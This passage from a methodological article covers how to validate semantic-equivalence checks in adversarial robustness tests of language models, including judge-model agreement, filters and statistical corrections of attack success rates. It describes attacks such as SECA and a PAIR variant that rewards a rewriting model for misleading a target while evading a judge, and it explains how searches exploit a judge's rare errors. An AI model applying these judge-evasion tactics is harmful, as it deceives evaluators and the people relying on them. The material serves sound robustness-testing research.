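The median edit distance for paraphrases and other model-written rewrites was as high as 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the judge was not just approving near-copies. Edit distance correlated only weakly with the judge's verdicts (−0.37). Cosine similarity would have added less information because it correlated more strongly with them (0.57).

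Edit distance can expose a trivial rewrite, but not one that changes the meaning and is still accepted by the judge. In one of the tool's examples, "What is the capital of France" becomes a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge rated the two as having the same meaning. The rewrite also changes enough text to pass the edit-distance check.

The low scores are just as hard to interpret without human labels. Edits that replace letters with look-alike symbols scored low, which the paper treats as expected even though it says a reader can recover the original meaning. If a reader can, the judge was wrong to reject them. The gap between 67% and 15% shows that the judge can separate the two broad groups, but some of the content-changing edits inserted hidden instructions, which are easier to recognise than a subtly altered question.

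### What does the Alternative Annotator Test license?

A tester who has a kappa of 0.65 or a precision of 0.8 still has to decide whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The tester then takes each person in turn:

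1. Set that person's labels aside. On each example, score the person and the model by the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
2. Find the share of examples on which the model scored at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scored at least as high as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
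4. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's share is higher than the person's reduced share.

The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

For example, suppose three people judge a pair and answer "same", "same" and "different", while the model answers "same". When the tester sets the third person aside, the model wins because its answer matches both of the remaining answers and the third person's matches neither. When the tester sets the first person aside, the model and that person tie because they both answered "same", which matches one of the two remaining answers.

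A pass justifies using the model on similar examples instead of recruiting another annotator of the same kind. It doesn't show that the model's labels are correct, and the allowance lets a model pass while doing slightly worse than the human annotators. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine datasets, though sometimes only with worked examples in the prompt. The tasks included rating summaries and examining skin lesions, but not judging paraphrases.

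A useless judge can also pass the standard version of the test when bad pairs are rare. Suppose three people all accept the same 95 of 100 pairs and reject the other five, while a model accepts all 100. Against each person, the model ties on 95 pairs and loses on five, so its share is 0.95 and the person's is 1. An allowance of 0.1 reduces the person's share to 0.9. The model's advantage is then statistically significant (p ≈ 0.012), even after the correction, so it passes without catching any bad pairs. Its kappa with each person is zero. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a tester could also include plenty of bad pairs in the sample.

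Weak annotators cause a similar problem, because a model can beat people who label carelessly. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed with each other. The studies by Liang and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues each had two annotators, too few for the test.

### Scale, consistency and expertise

The main advantage of a judge model is speed. A SECA attack takes about two minutes, including every call to the judge. If a person had to approve each promising paraphrase, an attack would take far longer, and a study of hundreds of questions and seven target models would hardly be practical.

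Judge models can also be more consistent than people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, three judge models and three people rated the same 300 items. Agreement was 0.82 among the models and 0.69 among the people, on a scale similar to kappa. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.78. Consistency helps a tester compare two versions of a model because the standard stays the same, but judges can also agree because they share a mistake.

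Judging SECA's rewritten questions takes expertise because they cover subjects such as anatomy, physics and international law. Few crowd workers could tell in all of these subjects whether a rewritten question still had the same answer. A judge model has at least some knowledge of each, but the comparison with two annotators doesn't show how its accuracy varied by subject.

On some related tasks, judge models agree closely with people. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of questions about privacy-protected records, uses a judge model to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference answer when the wording differs. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.91. But the task of the models being judged was to answer correctly, not to find wording that would mislead another model.

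A judge model is also much better than a loose similarity threshold. Sharma and colleagues ran a version of GCG that swapped words in the question and required a minimum cosine similarity to the original. At minimums from 0.75 to 0.95, nearly every attack seemed to succeed, but the judge rejected at least 84% of these successes. Even at a minimum of 0.99, it rejected 75% for one target model and 80% for the other. The rates are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions per setting, but the difference between the two checks is large.

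### How do the newest judges do?

One of the most thorough tests of models from late 2026 concerns grammar, not paraphrase. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examined pairs of sentences in which one is labeled grammatical and the other ungrammatical. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence labeled grammatical, so the label lacked human support. The researchers asked three models to find these unsupported labels, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately.

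| Judge | Unsupported labels caught | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 86.9% |
| Five people | 44% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 9% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 39% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 20% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating | 52% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 17% | 93.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 38% | 81.2% |
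| Majority of the three models, choosing | 11% | 94.9% |

When choosing, each model agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but caught fewer than half as many unsupported labels as one person. Humans supported about 95% of the labels, so even a judge that approved every label would have high agreement. Only 19 labels were unsupported, so the percentages caught are rough. On a larger set in Quebec French, with 112 unsupported labels, the models caught 38% to 46% when choosing, closer to the 50% that one person caught.

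A robustness test can have the same problem. If most paraphrases preserve meaning, a judge can agree with people on most of them and still fail to catch many of the bad ones.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

The results in the table also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the same models rated sentences instead of choosing between them, they caught at least twice the share of unsupported labels in English, but they also objected to many more of the labels that people supported. When Tang and Qu showed the models the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it, the models caught 28% to 40% of the unsupported labels, still fewer than one person caught.

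Showing a judge the expected answer may also bias it. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studied judges that score whether two records describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the label, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 to 0.87 for pairs that didn't match, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for pairs that did. The paper attributes this difference to anchoring on the label. Low variation in the human scores may explain part of it, since they averaged 9.8 for matching pairs, apparently out of 10, and correlations tend to be low when scores barely vary.

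SECA's judge sees the correct answer to the original question, but no label saying that the reworded question is equivalent. Expecting that answer may make the judge less likely to notice when the reworded question has a different one. A tester could check for this by running the judge with and without the answer on question pairs that people have labelled for equivalence.

Small differences in the judge's instructions also matter, because two studies can both require "semantic equivalence" and still accept different paraphrases. SECA's judge has to reject any information that isn't in the original question or its options. The judge used by Sharma and colleagues may accept new information if it is important to the question and doesn't contradict it. Under that rule, a judge could accept the added condition that Hercules Capital's competitors belong to the same industry.

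### Errors shared with the target model

A judge model may misinterpret the same sentences that the target model misinterprets. Suppose a paraphrase preserves the meaning, but the target misinterprets it and changes its answer. If the judge makes the same mistake, it rejects the paraphrase, and a real failure is left out of the results. If a paraphrase changes the meaning and neither model detects the change, the target's unchanged answer is counted as correct. In both cases, the target looks more robust than it is. False alarms occur when the target detects a change in meaning that the judge misses.

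Tang and Qu found evidence that language models share errors. They tested ten smaller models on pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged than on the rest. The gap was only 13.7 points for pairs flagged by a single person, which suggests that the larger gap was not just due to some pairs being hard for everyone. Removing the pairs Gemini flagged raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. The models' ranking barely changed, so the filter mainly inflated their scores.

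Sharma and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as both the judge and one of the target models. They checked for favouritism and found that the judge agreed with people about equally well on its own answers and on GPT-5-nano's. The check covered verdicts on whether answers were faithful, but not on whether questions were equivalent.

As with human judges, using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each wrongly accept 20% of bad paraphrases will both accept 4% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if their mistakes are the same. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the paraphrases that several judges, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, all accepted, and report consistent results. This makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the findings, but it can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

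### Search pressure on the judge

A search can find a judge model's rare mistakes, just as it can find those of a similarity score. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of paraphrases that change the meaning, and it sees 30 of them during one attack, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

Some attacks create an even more direct incentive to get past the judge. Sharma and colleagues adapted a method called PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a question to earn a higher reward. The reward rises with the number of faults in the target model's answer and falls sharply if a judge rejects the question as not equivalent. The rewriting model is also told to try tactics such as adding ambiguity and subtle hints. The best way to earn the reward may therefore be to change the question just enough to affect the answer but not enough for the judge to notice.

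Better writing may also make mistakes harder to catch. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judge models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.8. But two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. The paper describes the judges as lenient on the strongest models. If the same happens with paraphrases, a judge could accept more bad ones from a stronger proposer even though its overall kappa stays high.

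## How should checks be combined and results reported?

A judge model makes too many mistakes to certify a result alone, and people can't read every candidate. A tester can combine them with other checks, in order of cost:

| Stage | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edits built to be safe | Limit the search to changes that rarely alter the meaning, such as typos that readers can undo | An edit that is usually safe fails in an unusual context |
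| Cheap automatic filters | Remove gibberish, exact copies and texts that have changed too much | A one-word reversal passes |
| Judge model, or tests and provers for code and queries | Compare the meanings | The search finds the check's mistakes |
| Human review of a random sample | Estimates how many bad changes remain | The sample is small, or the reviewers make mistakes |

The order of the automatic checks usually affects only how long they take to run, because a candidate has to pass them all. Suppose a filter takes a hundredth of a second per candidate, a judge model takes a second, and the filter rejects 80% of 100,000 candidates. Running the filter first takes about 6 hours, while running the judge first takes about 28.

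Each extra filter also rejects some valid changes. If three filters each reject 10% of the valid changes, and their mistakes are independent, only 73% survive.

### Entailment in both directions, then fluency

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small classifiers of film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. Their main method works as follows:

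1. Hide each word in turn to find the one that most affects the classifier's answer.
2. Have a language model remove that word or replace it with a weaker one. Another version inserts a distracting word instead.
3. Use an inference model to estimate the probability that the original entails the new text, and the probability that the new text entails the original. Reject the new text unless both are above 0.08.
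4. Use GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is high when a text is surprising. Reject the new text if its perplexity is more than about 35% higher than the original's.

Testing only whether the original text entails the perturbed text would miss deletions. "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" entails "The plot was weak", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one.

When the researchers deleted the most important word from film reviews, the classifier DistilBERT changed its answer on 17.57% of the new texts. Only 1.71% of the new texts both changed the answer and passed the filters.

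However, Chen and Besenk chose the thresholds by looking at how many answer-changing texts remained at each level, not by comparing the filters with human labels. The entailment threshold is very loose. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which passes both filters although it may well turn a positive review into a negative one.

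Paid annotators then judged a sample of the rewrites. The study's columns for the two kinds of error seem to be swapped, because the stated precision of 94.7% fits only this arrangement:

| Entailment filter | Annotators said the label was unchanged | Annotators said the label had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Rejected | 66 | 42 |

The filter raised the share of label-preserving texts from 82% to 95%, but it also rejected 27% of the texts that preserved the label. The fluency filter rejected only 6% of the fluent texts, but 24% of the texts it accepted were not fluent.

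The filters' accuracy also varied by method. They accepted 81% of the texts in which a language model had weakened a word, and annotators found 74% of those texts both fluent and label-preserving. For plain deletion, the figures were 38% and 19%. Comparing methods by the filters alone would therefore make deletion look better than it is.

Rule-based methods are much faster, though. They took 0.22 seconds on average to produce and check a text, compared with 4.71 seconds for a language model. Counting only texts that passed the filters and changed the answer, the rule-based methods found one about every 14 seconds and the language model found one about every two minutes. The rule-based methods save computing time, but testers need more time to weed out the bad edits.

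### A benchmark in which people check every text

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for Tibetan script. Three attacks altered news titles and opinion sentences to fool a Tibetan version of BERT. An automatic filter then removed any text whose edit distance from the original was more than a tenth of its length, so a 30-character title could have at most three changed characters. Three annotators scored the remaining texts from 1 to 5, and only those that all three scored 4 or 5 entered the benchmark. This rule is stricter than AdvGLUE's four votes out of five, and probably rejects more good texts.

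The scoring guide also lets annotators give a 5 either because they can't see any change in the text's appearance or because the meaning hasn't changed. Replacing a syllable with a look-alike could earn a 5 even if it produces a different word. The scores are therefore better evidence that the changes are hard to notice than that they preserve meaning.

Three other models that can read Tibetan classified 56% to 57% of the benchmark correctly. To tell how much the changes lowered their accuracy, a reader would also need their scores on the original texts. The attacks were designed to fool a different model, so a search aimed directly at these three would probably find more failures.

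### Approving a rule once

People don't have to judge every output if the same edit occurs thousands of times. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had people approve search-and-replace rules, such as "movie → film", instead of individual sentences. Their method finds these rules in four steps:

1. Paraphrase each sentence by translating it into other languages and back, and keep the paraphrases that change the target model's answer.
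2. Turn each change into several possible rules. "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" suggest "What → Which", but also the narrower "What color → Which color".
3. Drop any rule that an automatic score rates as meaning-preserving for less than 90% of sentences. This removes "What → Which", which would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
4. Choose rules that change many answers and overlap little, and have a person accept or reject each one.

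Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing each reviewed 20 rules for each of two tasks. On average, they accepted 17.3 rules for classifying film reviews but only 8.7 for answering questions about images. One rule they rejected, "on → in", turns "What is on?" into "What is in?"

The reviews took about 5 minutes for the film task and 10 for the image task. The accepted rules, at most ten per person, changed 10.9% of the models' correct answers on the film task and 14.2% on the image task. The rules the same people had written themselves took longer to produce and changed only about 3%.

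A rule that meets the 90% standard may still alter the meaning of one sentence in ten. The published rules each changed only about 1% to 4% of correct answers, so in principle all those changes could come from sentences whose meaning the rule altered. Reviewers should therefore check sentences on which the rule changed the model's answer, as well as typical ones.

Such a rule may need a new review when the task changes, although Terragni describes defining one as a one-time effort. One rule for film reviews, "is → was", rarely affects whether a review is positive, but it would change the answer to "Who is the president?" Cho and colleagues note that replacing "tallest" with "highest" is harmless in a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a review's sentiment score.

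A rule can also fail on an unusual input. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule for YAML, a text format often used for configuration files. A language model proposed that adding spaces, tabs and blank lines to the end of a YAML file shouldn't change how a program reads it. Random testing produced 141 alarms. All were false for the same reason: a block of literal text can run to the end of a YAML file, and the added spaces then become part of that text. The researchers restricted the rule to files ending in a line break, but the next run produced 162 alarms on other kinds of input.

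### Correcting the success rate

Suppose a search reports success on 300 of 1,000 inputs. Reviewers check a random sample of 100 successes and find that 70 are valid. The corrected success rate is

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21%.

The standard error of the 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 61% to 79%. Multiplying both ends by 0.30 gives an interval of about 18% to 24% for the corrected rate.

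This calculation treats the 30% as exact, which is reasonable if the claim concerns only these 1,000 inputs. If the inputs are a random sample from a larger population, the 30% is uncertain too, but the interval widens only from 18.3–23.7% to 17.7–24.4% because most of the uncertainty comes from the small audit.

The 21% rate may still understate the model's weakness. The search stops on each input at the first successful change, and on about 90 inputs that change was probably invalid. If continuing the search would have found a valid change for a third of those inputs, the rate would be 24%, or 30% if it would have found one for all of them.

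When Ribeiro and colleagues took only the paraphrase with the best automatic score, they got a valid adversarial example for 36% of image questions and 26% of review sentences. When people could choose from the top five, the figures rose to 45% and 33%. A tester can therefore save several successes for each input and let reviewers look for a valid one.

### How false accepts and false rejects distort the result

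A false accept can turn a correct response into a reported failure, so the model looks weaker than it is. A false reject can remove a real failure, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

These errors can offset each other. Suppose a search finds a valid change that makes the model fail on 250 of 1,000 inputs, but the check rejects 50 of these changes and accepts an invalid change on 40 other inputs. The reported success rate is 24%, close to the true 25%, but one in six reported successes is invalid. Auditing only the successes would remove the 40 invalid ones and lower the estimate to 20%, which is further from the true rate.

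The tester therefore also needs to audit a random sample of rejected candidates that changed the model's answer. If the two audits show that the check rejects 20% of valid changes, the corrected number is 200 / 0.8 = 250.

This example has one candidate per input. If a check wrongly rejects a valid change, a longer search can often find another for the same input, unless the check rejects a whole class of changes. For example, a prover may reject changes that use SQL features it doesn't support, and an edit-distance limit may reject most paraphrases.

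False rejects probably explain only a small part of the fall from 17.57% to 1.71% in the film-review test. At the false-reject rates found in the human check, the filters would have kept most of the original successes if those had been valid. But those rates were measured on a mixture of rewrites, and the filters may have wrongly rejected a larger share of the deletions that changed the classifier's answer.

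### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

A judge model can make a small human sample go further. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels a large set of candidates, and people label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled. The simplest version is

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge accepts 72% of 10,000 candidates. In the sample, it accepts 71% and people accept 68%. The estimate is 72 + (68 − 71), or 69%.

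A refined version multiplies both of the judge's rates by a number λ, which is smaller when the judge is less informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. Suppose that 70% of candidates are valid, and that the judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and rejects 70% of the rest. With the best λ and a very large set of judge labels, 100 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 160 would without the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels required. If the judge is uninformative, these become the ordinary formulas, and using the judge does not lower the number required.

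Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical screening. Let p be the share of candidates the judge accepts, q₁ the share of valid candidates it accepts, and q₀ the share of invalid candidates it rejects. Then

true share of valid candidates = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With p = 0.72, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the estimate is 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%. The denominator falls from 1 for a perfect judge to 0 for a useless one, so with a poor judge, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the estimate.

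These methods depend on several assumptions:

- The human sample is representative. Most versions also assume that the tester doesn't choose items after seeing earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though some newer ones allow this.
- The human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) lists human mistakes among the things its own method doesn't fully model.
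- For the screening formula, the judge's error rates are the same in the human sample and in the set to be corrected.

An attack's search tends to find cases the judge gets wrong, so the judge's error rate may be higher on the attack's successes than the rate measured on ordinary paraphrases. This would violate the last assumption.

If the judge also filtered the search, it has accepted every reported success. Its labels then contain no information about which successes are valid, so prediction-powered inference gives the same answer as the human sample alone. The screening formula, with p = 1 and the error rates above, gives an impossible 117%. The tester needs either a plain human audit or a different judge that was not used in the search.

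Using the same error rates for two target models is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With shared error rates, the screening formula put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 15 points. A tester comparing the robustness of two models should therefore audit each model's successes separately.

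### What to disclose

Fiedler recommends that researchers publish the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor. For a test based on perturbations, a report should state:

- the oracle, including who the reviewers were, what they knew about the subject, and how the tester combined their answers;
- the exact question they answered, whether it concerned similarity, meaning or the correct label, and whether they saw the original;
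- how many successes they audited, how the tester chose them, and how many were valid;
- how often the check accepted bad changes and rejected good ones, with the counts as well as the percentages;
- whether the search used the final check to choose or filter candidates.

Counts let readers calculate whichever error rate they need, and catch mistakes such as swapped columns. For the invented search, a short report might read:

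> With a judge model as a filter, the search produced apparent successes on 300 of 1,000 inputs. Three reviewers who had not worked on the search compared a random 100 of these with the originals. For 70 of them, at least two reviewers judged that the correct answer was unchanged, which gives a corrected success rate of 21% (95% interval: 18% to 24%). The reviewers also checked 100 random candidates that had changed the model's answer but failed the filter, and found 12 valid.
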